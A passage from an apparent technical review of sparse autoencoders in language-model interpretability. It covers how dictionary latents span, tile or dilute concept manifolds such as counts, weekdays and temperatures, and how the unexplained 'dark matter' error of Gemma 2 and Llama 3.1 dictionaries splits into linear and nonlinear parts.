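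The mechanism may not be specific to line breaks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found the same geometric pattern in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct when the model had to write a sentence of a set length ending in a given word.

### What the dictionary costs here

Gurnee and colleagues think they probably could not have found the mechanism without the dictionary. They first tried probes and edits alone, but made little progress because they did not know that the model represents line width separately from the character count, or that it does so only at line breaks. The latents revealed both quantities without anyone having to name them in advance.

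The latents were nevertheless hard to understand individually. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their differences became clear only on the specially prepared texts. T-Tech had a similar problem with public SAEs, whose automatically generated descriptions often missed a latent's role in tracking position. The fragmentation also complicates the account of attention, because a boundary head that performs one rotation geometrically has to be described as a list of interactions between count latents and width latents.

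Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions valid but the geometric one much simpler. However, finding the geometric description took a lot of researcher time and depended on knowing which quantity to measure. They expect this approach to be difficult for concepts that are harder to put on a numerical scale, and they call for methods to find such curves automatically.

Only ten latents cover 150 counts. A basis for six dimensions would need twelve, two per axis, and would often need more of them active at once. Gurnee and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes and found latents with very similar ranges in each. They take this as evidence that the ever-finer tiling Michaud and colleagues feared does not occur here.

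However, a curve is a favourable case because tiling error falls as $1/n^2$. Even so, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the allocation model predicts about three times as many latents on the curve in a dictionary ten times as large. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the ranges. Noise in the count could also explain why the ranges aren't finer, since narrower ranges are of little use when the count is uncertain by several characters.

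Ten is also an undercount of the latents involved. Gurnee and colleagues found three that cover roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters. One is active at all line widths, another is more active on long lines, and the third is more active near the end of a line. These latents divide the range by context instead of into narrower intervals.

Gurnee and colleagues describe their reconstruction of the curve as "high-quality" but do not report its error. Their plots compare averages, which leave out errors on individual tokens. T-Tech projected the average activations onto the span of selected SAE latents, and the result almost overlapped the original curve in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. But a projection can use any amount of each latent, including negative amounts, so it measures what the directions could represent together rather than what the SAE reconstructs.

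## How sparse autoencoders span, tile or dilute concept manifolds

Neighbouring latents overlap among the ten counting latents in Haiku, so the ten are neither a basis for the curve's six dimensions nor a set of separate tiles. Bhalla and colleagues define several such arrangements of latents and test for them, first in synthetic data with known manifolds and then in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Subspace capture

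They begin with a model of activations that they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds present on an input, $m_i$ is a point on manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$, and $f_i$ places that point in activation space. If every manifold is a ray, this is the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. The formula resembles the sum of multidimensional features that Engels and colleagues proposed, but each feature must lie on a smooth curve or surface. Bhalla and colleagues use the formula to define what a successful dictionary would do, and do not claim that it describes language models exactly.

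Subspace capture is their formal version of spanning. A dictionary captures a manifold if one fixed group of latents $S^*$, no larger than the dimension $k$ of the manifold's subspace, reconstructs every point on the manifold to within a small error:

$$\Big\|x_m - \sum_{i\in S^*} z_i(x_m)\,D_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon$$

$D_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $z_i(x_m)$ is the value that the SAE gives it at the point $x_m$.

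The limit of $k$ latents is slightly too strict for an SAE because its latents cannot be negative, so a circle centred on the origin needs three latents instead of two. By a short calculation, two perpendicular latents explain at most half of the circle's variance, and no pair explains more than 75%.

Bhalla and colleagues also considered dictionaries whose entries are points instead of directions. Such a dictionary reconstructs an activation as a weighted average of landmark points, which suits a single curved surface but not several surfaces added together. If a text contains both a weekday and a month, each landmark has to represent one weekday-month pair, so covering every pair takes 84 landmarks. A dictionary of directions needs only 19 latents, 7 for weekdays and 12 for months, because their contributions add. A point-based SAE called SpaDE left about 38% of the variance unexplained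 in Llama, far more than the direction-based SAEs.

### When good reconstruction implies capture

A theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which low reconstruction error leads to capture. The conditions are that the dictionary contains $k$ latents that form a basis of the manifold's subspace, and that the absolute cosine similarity between any two latents in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$. If both hold and the SAE reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most $\lambda$, an ideal sparse decoder using the same dictionary captures the manifold with an error of the same order.

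The theorem requires the dictionary's coherence, the highest similarity between any two latents, to be below 1/3 for a circle and below 1/5 for a manifold in a three-dimensional subspace. This condition excludes tiling, because neighbouring latents are too similar even in the seven-latent weekday dictionary. The theorem also assumes that a suitable basis exists, and gives no reason to expect that training will produce one.

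The ideal decoder in the proof is orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time. At each step, it adds the latent that best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, then recalculates the amounts of all the latents selected so far, which can be negative. A trained encoder has to choose all its latents at once, with a single matrix multiplication followed by a rule such as ReLU or top-k.

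The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder of this simple form must have this gap, even when the correct sparse code is recoverable in principle. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that more training data does not remove it. On synthetic data, the recovery score of a method that infers each code by repeated optimisation rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 with a thousand training samples, while the gap remained for SAEs. An SAE may therefore contain the right basis for a manifold and still activate other latents.

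### A benchmark of 48 manifolds

The synthetic benchmark contains 48 manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Bhalla and colleagues gave them all the same average size and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every input is the sum of one random point from each of four manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. The team trained top-k SAEs with 512 latents on two million inputs, varying the number of active latents from 3 to 25.

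Their main measure, restricted $R^2$, tests whether a few latents are enough to reconstruct a manifold. For each manifold, they took the inputs on which it was present and selected $n$ latents one at a time, choosing the direction that explained most of the remaining variance in the manifold's true contribution. They then set all other latents to zero and compared the reconstruction with that contribution:

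$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \|m_j - \hat{m}_j^{(n)}\|^2}{\sum_j \|m_j - \bar{m}\|^2}$$

A value near 1 when $n$ equals the subspace's dimension indicates capture. The calculation uses the values the SAE actually produced, so it includes the effect of the amortisation gap.

Restricted $R^2$ was highest with about four active latents and lower with fewer or more. Bhalla and colleagues interpret this pattern as a shift through three regimes.

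| | Shattering | Capture | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents per input | Few | Intermediate | Many |
| Latents used for the whole manifold | Many more than its dimension | About its dimension | Many more than its dimension |
| Latents active at one point | One or a few | The whole group | A redundant group that changes gradually |

They call tiling "shattering" when the latents' regions hardly overlap. The SAEs with few active latents did not fit this description neatly, because many of their latents responded to several unrelated manifolds.

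The position of the peak is less certain than the general pattern, because the experiment tested only one setting below it, three active latents. The peak also occurs at fewer active latents than the geometry would suggest. The 48 subspaces have about 126 dimensions in total, or 2.6 each, so spanning four manifolds exactly would take about ten active latents on average. At the peak, the SAE has only four, one for each manifold. Another of the paper's measures, described below, separated the manifolds most clearly with roughly 8 to 16 active latents, which fits the estimate of ten better.

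The same total makes the benchmark easier than a language model in one respect. The subspaces just fit into 128 dimensions, so the manifolds are not in superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' criterion. The SAEs also have more than enough latents to span all the manifolds, since two per dimension would take about 252 of the 512. The SAEs that diluted the manifolds did so even though a compact solution was available.

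### Ages, temperatures, colours and days in Llama

For the language-model experiments, Bhalla and colleagues recorded layer 19 activations in Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each prompt. They used 99 ages in sentences such as "They are 42 years old", 150 temperatures, about 900 colours given as hex codes, and 420 combinations of a weekday and a clock time. Other sets covered years, geographical coordinates, formality, sentence length and political bias.

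Twenty-five direction-based SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens of general text, each with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They were of five types: L1, JumpReLU, top-k, BatchTopK (which limits active latents across a whole batch) and Matryoshka (which arranges latents in nested groups). Their FVU ranged from 0.04 to 0.16. The main analysis was meant to include only SAEs with an FVU below 0.15, but nine slightly exceeded this limit.

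Explaining Llama's manifolds took more latents than capture allows. As Bhalla and colleagues added latents to the restricted group, the variance explained kept rising until the number of latents was well above the dimension of the manifold's subspace. They report this only as a single curve averaged over manifolds and SAE types, which doesn't show whether weekdays were closer to capture than colours.

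Part of the excess may come from the prompts. In the benchmark, each manifold's true contribution is known, but in Llama it has to be estimated from text that also varies in other ways. For example, the weekday prompts include clock times, which Gupta and colleagues found that Llama represents almost entirely outside the weekday plane. Latents for the time of day could therefore inflate the number of latents the weekday manifold seems to need.

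Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activity of the ten most important latents for calendar years and found smooth, overlapping profiles, which they compare to the tuning curves of neurons. Most SAEs had some latents for the last digit of the year, each active for every tenth year, and others for the decade. A last-digit latent divides the years differently from a decade latent and does not cover a single local patch of the manifold. Describing a year requires both kinds.

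Sampling points throughout the space around the weekday manifold and recording the most active latent at each showed that different latents covered different days. The shapes of the regions where each latent was most active depended on the SAE. Top-k SAEs divided the space by angle, as expected from an encoder that only compares latents with each other, while L1 SAEs divided it with straight boundaries. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature manifold and one for extreme heat at the other.

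### Grouping latents by when they are active

If a manifold is divided among many latents, researchers need a way to find which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because latents that span a subspace can be nearly perpendicular, and latents that tile neighbouring regions of a manifold may also point in different directions. They instead use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets.

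The model ignores how strongly each latent is active and records only whether it is on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$). The probability of a pattern is

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is on. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to be on together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent once all the other latents are known.

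A made-up example shows why the other latents matter. Suppose one latent responds to ovens, another to sugar and a third to recipes in general. With the other latents held fixed, the coupling between two latents is

$$J = \frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{n_{\text{both}}\,n_{\text{neither}}}{n_{\text{first only}}\,n_{\text{second only}}}$$

| Number of tokens | Both on | First only | Second only | Neither | $J$ |
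|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven and sugar, in recipes | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Oven and sugar, elsewhere | 8 | 72 | 72 | 648 | 0 |
| Oven and sugar, all text | 58 | 122 | 122 | 698 | 0.25 |
| Cold and hot, all text | 1 | 99 | 99 | 801 | −0.63 |

The oven and sugar latents seem related over all text only because both are common in recipes. Once the model includes the recipe latent, their coupling is zero. The cold and hot latents are on together once, versus ten times expected by chance, so their coupling is strongly negative. The method groups latents by the size of their coupling, regardless of sign, so it would put cold and hot in the same group.

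Fitting the full model directly would require summing over every possible on/off pattern, and 512 latents have $2^{512}$ of them. Bhalla and colleagues instead fit the couplings to predict whether each latent is on from the state of all the others. They then divide the latents into strongly coupled groups and check whether each group's activity is low-dimensional. In the benchmark, the groups matched the true manifolds and reproduced their shapes.

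Positive couplings are meant to indicate capture, negative couplings shattering, and a mix of signs dilution. This rule can fail for a manifold centred on the origin. If four latents span a circle by pointing right, left, up and down, the latents in each of the two opposite pairs exclude each other, while those in the other four pairs are often on together. The couplings then have mixed signs, so a perfectly spanned circle could look like dilution.

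Bhalla and colleagues compared methods of grouping latents in Llama, using the three most important latents for each of colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings clearly separated the three sets, but similarity of direction did not. A much simpler measure did as well as the Ising model: the probability that one latent is on when another is.

The test used only nine latents, and the way they were chosen probably put similarity of direction at a disadvantage. Each new latent had to explain variance that the earlier ones missed, which favours latents pointing in different directions. The search by Engels and colleagues links each latent to its nearest neighbours, so it can follow a chain around the weekday circle. If only three of seven evenly spaced latents remain, and none are neighbours, the chain breaks because their pairwise similarities are −0.22, −0.22 and −0.90.

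Exclusion is an imperfect clue that latents form a manifold, since latents for French and for Python code are seldom on together but do not form one. For rare latents, exclusion is also hard to distinguish from chance, because two unrelated latents that are each on for 0.1% of tokens would coincide only about once in a million tokens.

When Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents, they found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without specifying these concepts in advance. They also found an unfamiliar group that seems to represent the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The method can therefore suggest new manifolds, but Bhalla and colleagues do not report what proportion of the groups had a clear meaning. Goodfire doubts that regrouping latents after training is the most efficient approach, and has since developed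 block-sparse featurizers, which learn small subspaces directly.

### Low error without a coherent description

Restricted $R^2$ measures fragmentation separately from unexplained variance. If ten latents together reconstruct a circle perfectly but no three of them can do so alone, restricted $R^2$ is low but the FVU is zero, because the other latents capture the variance that any three miss.

Total error can fall while capture gets worse. Allowing more active latents usually lowers the total error. In Bhalla and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, going from 64 to 256 active latents reduced the FVU from 0.142 to 0.117. In the benchmark, allowing more than about four active latents made capture worse. Bhalla and colleagues did not measure both effects on the same manifolds in Llama, but these results and the hand-built weekday dictionaries together are good evidence that a low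 FVU does not establish capture.

Making latents more coherent can also increase reconstruction error. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on an image model with a loss that encourages neighbouring image patches to use the same latents. The latents matched whole objects and regions better, but reconstruction became somewhat worse. The paper addresses fragmentation across an image, not along a concept manifold, so it supports only the general point that coherence and accurate reconstruction can conflict.

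A dictionary can fail to recover the true features even when there are no manifolds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used synthetic activations made from 3,200 one-dimensional features in 100 dimensions. Three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Latents that do not match recognisable concepts are therefore weak evidence of a manifold unless researchers can show that the latents form one when combined, as in the weekday case.

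### Do manifolds explain unstable dictionaries?

SAEs trained on the same activations but from different random starting points often learn different latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could explain much of this, because many different bases or tilings represent the same manifold equally well. In support, they found that the latents' directions matched poorly across their Llama SAEs, but the latents' activity on inputs from a single manifold was organised in much the same way.

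This comparison is weak evidence about the cause of the instability. Any two SAEs that reconstruct the same manifold accurately must preserve its shape in their latents, so their activity on that manifold should agree whatever makes the rest of the dictionary unstable. It also compared SAEs of different types, whereas the original problem concerns SAEs that differ only in their random starts.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random start, and counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in nearly every other SAE, and about 10% reappeared in almost none.

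Some results fit the manifold explanation. The individual unstable latents differed from one SAE to the next, but they lay in largely the same subspace. In synthetic data where 20 of 100 features shared a plane, the SAEs found the plane but divided it differently each time. Shared low-dimensional structure is therefore enough to cause instability.

However, the unstable latents in GPT-2 do not look much like parts of concept manifolds. Many respond to fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Unstable latents are active less than half as often as stable ones, and removing them barely affects reconstruction. Their shared subspace has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, lower than for stable latents but far higher than for a weekday circle. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that shared subspaces explain every unstable latent.

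Their test would also miss the simplest case of what Bhalla and colleagues describe. If two SAEs each tile a circle with seven evenly spaced latents, starting at different angles, every latent in one is within 26 degrees of a latent in the other. Their cosine similarity is then at least 0.90, so the test would count all seven as stable.

The training method also matters. An L1 SAE trained on the same GPT-2 activations, with a similar number of active latents, had only 0.3% unstable latents, although it left more variance unexplained. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes some instability to the freedom to rescale latents and to having separate encoder and decoder weights. Its method, which links these weights, made both ReLU and top-k dictionaries more consistent. Manifolds may contribute to instability, but there is no good evidence that they are its main cause.

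### Steering with a single latent

Researchers sometimes try to change a model's behaviour by increasing the value of one latent, but the results are often unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this pushes the activation off a curved manifold instead of moving it along the manifold.

For example, suppose each day on the weekday circle has its own latent, and a researcher tries to change Monday to Wednesday by adding the Wednesday latent at full strength. The sum of the two vectors points halfway between them, at Tuesday, and is about 25% longer than a normal weekday vector. To reach Wednesday, the researcher also has to remove the Monday latent, which requires knowing that the two latents belong to the same group.

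Bhalla and colleagues did not test this explanation with latents. Their steering experiments moved Llama's activations between the averages for neighbouring values, such as successive ranges of temperature, and the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. Such results show that the manifold affects the output, though not, as the weekday experiments showed, that the model uses the points in between. The experiments also did not include a comparison with single-latent steering. A direct test would steer with one latent and then with its whole group, for concepts with and without a known manifold, and check whether the group helps only where there is a manifold.

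## What the unexplained variance of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 dictionaries consists of

Grouping latents can recover a manifold from the variance a dictionary explains, but it cannot show what makes up the unexplained variance. Researchers have studied the unexplained variance by measuring how quickly it shrinks as dictionaries grow and by trying to predict it from the original activation.

### An error that stops shrinking

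If every feature were a single direction, a larger dictionary would find more of them and its error should keep falling. Gao and colleagues found that the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries levelled off instead. For a dictionary with $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active, their fitted formula is approximately

$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

Here $L$ is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so it is an FVU. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on $n$. With 64 active latents, the second term is 0.19, so the formula predicts that a dictionary of any size would leave at least 19% of the variance unexplained. At 16 million latents, the formula gives a total of 0.26, about 70% of which comes from the second term. Allowing more active latents lowers the second term slowly,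 to 0.17 at $k = 256$.

Gao and colleagues call the constant an irreducible loss. They did not expect one, because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct any activation perfectly. They suggest that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured ones resemble random noise. When they trained SAEs with $n$ latents on 768-dimensional random noise, the error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 activations of a similar size. Ten times as many latents would remove about 9% of the error on noise and 45% of the error on GPT-2. The error on noise would look almost constant over the range of sizes that researchers can practically train.

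Manifolds do not automatically produce such a constant. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a dictionary may need more latents to approximate a curved manifold more finely, but that curvature alone does not prove that some error must always remain. Under the tiling formula, for example, the error on a circle falls toward zero as $1/n^2$, and a manifold would need about 50 intrinsic dimensions for its error to fall as slowly as the error on noise.

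Very rare features could also explain the levelling off. In his note on dark matter for Anthropic, Olah guessed that each San Francisco neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks that Claude can recognise. He took this as a sign that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as his team had found, and suggested that the vast majority may be very rare.

Each of these features would add little to the error because it is rarely present. Their total contribution depends on how quickly frequency falls from one feature to the next, which the exponent $\alpha$ describes in Michaud and colleagues' allocation model. In the model's benign case, a tenfold larger dictionary removes 68% of the loss from missing features if $\alpha = 0.5$, but only 11% if $\alpha = 0.05$. A long enough list of rare features could therefore be hard to distinguish from noise or a high-dimensional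 manifold using only the curve of error against dictionary size.

### Splitting the error with a linear map

In their study of dark matter, Engels, Smith and Tegmark analyzed the error vector, $e = x - \hat{x}$. They used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset, and left out the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This gave them about 247,000 activation vectors per layer. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest. The 329 SAEs came from two public collections, Gemma Scope (for Gemma 2 2B and 9B) and Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B).

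They looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation:

$$B = \arg\min_{B}\; E\,\|Bx - e\|^2$$

The prediction $Bx$ is the linear error, and what remains, $e - Bx$, is the nonlinear error. The corresponding share of the variance is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx)$$

This is the variance still unexplained after adding the linear prediction of the error to the SAE's reconstruction.

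A missing direction is the simplest source of linear error. If a dictionary has no latent for French, its error on French text includes the French direction, scaled by how strongly the model represents it. If that direction is perpendicular to the other features, a matrix that projects activations onto it reproduces this part of the error exactly.

Between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector was linearly predictable, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for dictionaries with more latents and for those with more active latents, as one would expect if larger dictionaries miss fewer directions.

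The error's squared length was even easier to predict, with a single linear function of the activation explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Such high predictability fits an error made of missing, nearly perpendicular features. For example, if the error could contain two perpendicular features, one always of length 2 and the other always of length 3, adding 4 when the first is present and 9 when the second is present would always give the correct squared length. In both Gemma and Llama, the prediction was most accurate in the middle layers and much less accurate in the first and last few.

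Engels and colleagues also checked whether the linear map was only correcting for shrinkage, the tendency of some SAEs to make reconstructions too short. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations. If shrinkage were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The similarity was about 0.5, so shrinkage explains only part of the linear error.

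### Linear and nonlinear error as dictionaries grow

The clearest measurements come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, for which Gemma Scope has dictionaries ranging from 16,000 to 1 million latents. Using those with about 60 active latents, Engels and colleagues fitted the total FVU as

$$\text{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

where $W$ is the number of latents. The nonlinear FVU was roughly constant at 0.122. The table applies these fits to several sizes, and its last column is an extrapolation.

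| Number of latents | 16,000 | 131,000 | 1 million | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total FVU | 0.311 | 0.251 | 0.219 | 0.186 |
| Linear error that falls with size | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Linear error that remains | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Nonlinear error | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |

Engels and colleagues attribute the part of the error that falls with dictionary size to features that smaller dictionaries lack. As this part shrinks, nonlinear error's share of the total rises from 39% at 16,000 latents to 56% at 1 million. With 60 active latents, the formula for GPT-4 gives almost the same floor, 0.19, but this may be a coincidence because the models and the SAEs' training methods differ.

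It is less certain that the nonlinear error stays constant in other layers and models. In two other layers of Gemma 2 9B and two of Gemma 2 2B, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although Gemma Scope has few SAEs for those layers. Llama Scope has only two dictionary sizes per layer, so Engels and colleagues did not test the trend in Llama 3.1. Allowing more active latents also lowered the nonlinear FVU.

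The same tokens tend to be hard to reconstruct at every dictionary size. A small Gemma dictionary's error on a token was a good predictor of a larger dictionary's error on the same token. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part on each token stayed mostly the same.

### What the nonlinear part might contain

Nonlinear error is the part of the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ that is not a linear function of the activation $x$, with its sign reversed. The paper does not derive this, but it follows from $e = x - \hat{x}$, because a linear map of $x$ can predict the $x$ term exactly. A feature that the dictionary ignores completely or reproduces exactly adds no nonlinear error. Nonlinear error appears when the SAE reconstructs a feature more accurately on some inputs than on others.

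Engels and colleagues reached a similar view with a model that divides the error into three sources. The first is features the SAE has not learned. The second is a dense component of the activation, such as noise, that no short sum of directions can represent. The third is introduced error, the mistakes the SAE makes when reconstructing features it has learned. They hypothesise that the linear error comes mostly from unlearned features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

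They tested this by treating an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, so that they knew every feature. They removed some latents and added noise either to the activations to imitate a dense component or to the reconstruction to imitate introduced error. The regression's estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the introduced error.

However, the method failed on activations built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Even when Engels and colleagues added no noise, removing features produced nonlinear error, which peaked when they had removed an intermediate number. They suspect that random directions lack some structure that real features have. The failure still matters for the Gemma results because it shows that missing one-dimensional features can cause nonlinear error if their directions overlap enough with those of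 other features.

Several tests on real activations suggest that linear and nonlinear error differ, though some of the differences are small. The squared length of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict linearly from the activation than that of the linear error, which is evidence that nonlinear error contains fewer missing directions. But if the error contained a circle centred on the origin, its squared length would also be hard to predict, because no linear function can detect that a point is somewhere on such a circle.

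Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a dictionary of 16,000 latents, for which the two parts were similar in size. The new SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear part and 54% in the linear part. Latents from the linear part also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test, in which Llama 3.1 70B described each latent and used the description to predict where the latent would be active. These differences are in the expected direction, but neither part was easy to learn. Very rare features might account for the poor result on the linear part.

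Another test added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction in the running model. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more. If the nonlinear error were only noise that later layers ignore, restoring it should not have helped. But restoring it would also help if the SAE had introduced the error, because that would correct the SAE's mistake. The test therefore shows that nonlinear error affects the model's output, but not that it contains undiscovered features.

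### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear part

A better encoder reduced the unexplained variance surprisingly little. Engels and colleagues kept the directions in the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries fixed and chose the active latents with gradient pursuit, which builds up each reconstruction step by step instead of choosing every latent at once. With the same number of active latents as before, the total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear FVU hardly changed. The amortisation gap at these settings therefore seems to cause only a small part of the nonlinear error. However, gradient pursuit is not guaranteed to find the best combination of latents, and the directions were trained with the original encoder, so a different training method might still do better.

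Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the error at layer 20 from earlier components of the network. In Gemma 2, the activation after a layer is the sum of the activation before it and the outputs of that layer's attention heads and MLP. SAE reconstructions of these components predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, and between 6% and 10% of the total error. Some of what looks nonlinear at one layer can therefore be predicted from earlier dictionaries. The layer's own reconstruction predicted about 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is much less informative because the nonlinear error is calculated from that same reconstruction.

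### Dictionaries for medical text

If unlearned features cause much of the linear error, that error should shrink when a dictionary needs to cover fewer topics. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this in *Resurrecting the Salmon* by training SAEs only on medical questions and answers. They used about 195,000 examples, or 50 million tokens, and recorded activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The dictionaries for the 9B model had between 16,000 and 1 million latents.

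These SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at every sparsity level tested. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear. The latents that Gemma Scope used for medical text included ones for the word "often" and for forms of "get".

The remaining error was smaller and less linearly predictable. This is good evidence that features missing from general dictionaries account for some of their linear error. The comparison favours the medical SAEs because Gemma Scope's latents had to cover all kinds of text, but the experiment was meant to test the effect of that difference.

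O'Neill and colleagues report that the nonlinear FVU was higher than for Gemma Scope. Because this measure is a share of the activation's total variance, a higher value means that nonlinear error increased, even though total error fell. This may be because a feature with no latents causes only linear error, while a feature with an imperfect set of latents causes some nonlinear error, so learning more features could increase the nonlinear part. The study did not check whether any of these features were manifolds.

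### Massive activations and feature interactions

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that published dark-matter figures measure different things, so researchers should not treat them as estimates of one quantity. Gemma 2 9B provides a good example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that a single direction holds 70% of the variance in a middle layer of this model, and 78% in Gemma 2 2B. The cause is a few unusually large values in the activations. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so the FVU for everything else is larger than the total FVU by a factor of about

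$$\frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

where $w_1$ is the share of variance in that direction. For Gemma 2 9B the factor is 3.3.

That factor of 3.3 cannot apply to the results of Engels and colleagues. Multiplying their total FVU of 0.311 by 3.3 gives 1.04, so the smallest dictionary would do worse on the remaining directions than predicting the mean. The dominant direction was probably much weaker in their data because they excluded the first 200 tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, excluding only the first token reduces that direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

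Massive activations also explain little of the remaining error in most models. Removing the dominant direction before training reduced the error outside it by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested.

Interactions between features are another possible source of unexplained variance. "Surprise" has different implications next to "birthday" and next to "diagnosis", and a sum of separate directions might not represent the difference. Claflin (2026) tested this idea in *Feature Integration Spaces*, using the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. He trained an SAE with 50,000 latents, then a second network to predict the SAE's error from the latents' values. One component of the second network added up separate contributions from the latents, and another used products of pairs of latents.

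Together the two components reduced the error by 23.4%, but the pairwise component provided only 4.5% of that reduction, or about 1% of the SAE's original error. The large contribution from separate latents may be due more to the SAE than to the model's features, because a well-trained decoder should already add up its latents in the best way. The SAE was trained with 1,024 active latents, but this comparison allowed only 250. Claflin got a larger improvement by training all the components together, and products of pairs again made a small but measurable contribution. The experiment gives no reason to think that pairwise interactions cause most of the error, though it covers only one model and one way of combining features.

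### Where the error from a manifold would appear

Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts can help show where manifolds contribute. The following derivation, which is not from a published paper, uses the circle with $n$ evenly spaced latents and one active latent per point.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the FVU of the circle. The reconstruction is the part of the point $x$ that lies along the active latent, so the error $e$ is perpendicular to it. This means that $x \cdot e = \|e\|^2$, which averages $\varepsilon$ on a circle of radius 1. With three or more latents, the symmetry of the arrangement makes the best linear prediction of the error a multiple of $x$. Least squares gives the multiple:

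$$c = \frac{E[x \cdot e]}{E\,\|x\|^2} = \varepsilon$$

The predicted error is therefore $\varepsilon x$, and its average squared length is $\varepsilon^2$. The full error has an average squared length of $\varepsilon$, so a linear map can predict only a share $\varepsilon$ of it. The remaining $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ is the nonlinear error.

| Share of the circle's variance | No latents | 3 latents | 7 latents | 12 latents | Spanned exactly |
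|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total error | 1 | 0.293 | 0.064 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Linear error | 1 | 0.086 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Nonlinear error | 0 | 0.207 | 0.060 | 0.022 | 0 |

A circle that the dictionary misses completely adds only linear error, as a missing direction does. A finely tiled circle adds almost only nonlinear error, and a spanned circle adds no error of either kind. This assumes that the circle's plane is perpendicular to other features and that the SAE always has a free active latent for it.

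Nonlinear error alone does not establish that a manifold is present, because other failures also produce it. If an ordinary direction is left out of the active latents on a random half of the inputs where it should appear, half of its error is linear and half is nonlinear. The formula may also explain why the method of Engels and colleagues failed on random directions. If the missing features account for a share $\varepsilon$ of the variance and the directions overlap heavily, the nonlinear error is again about $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is largest when half of the variance is missing.

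In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, nonlinear error is 12.2% of the variance, so tiled manifolds could account for at most about that much. That is just over half of the total error at 1 million latents. The nonlinear error also includes encoder mistakes, feature interactions, and any noise or dense components that the linear map did not capture.

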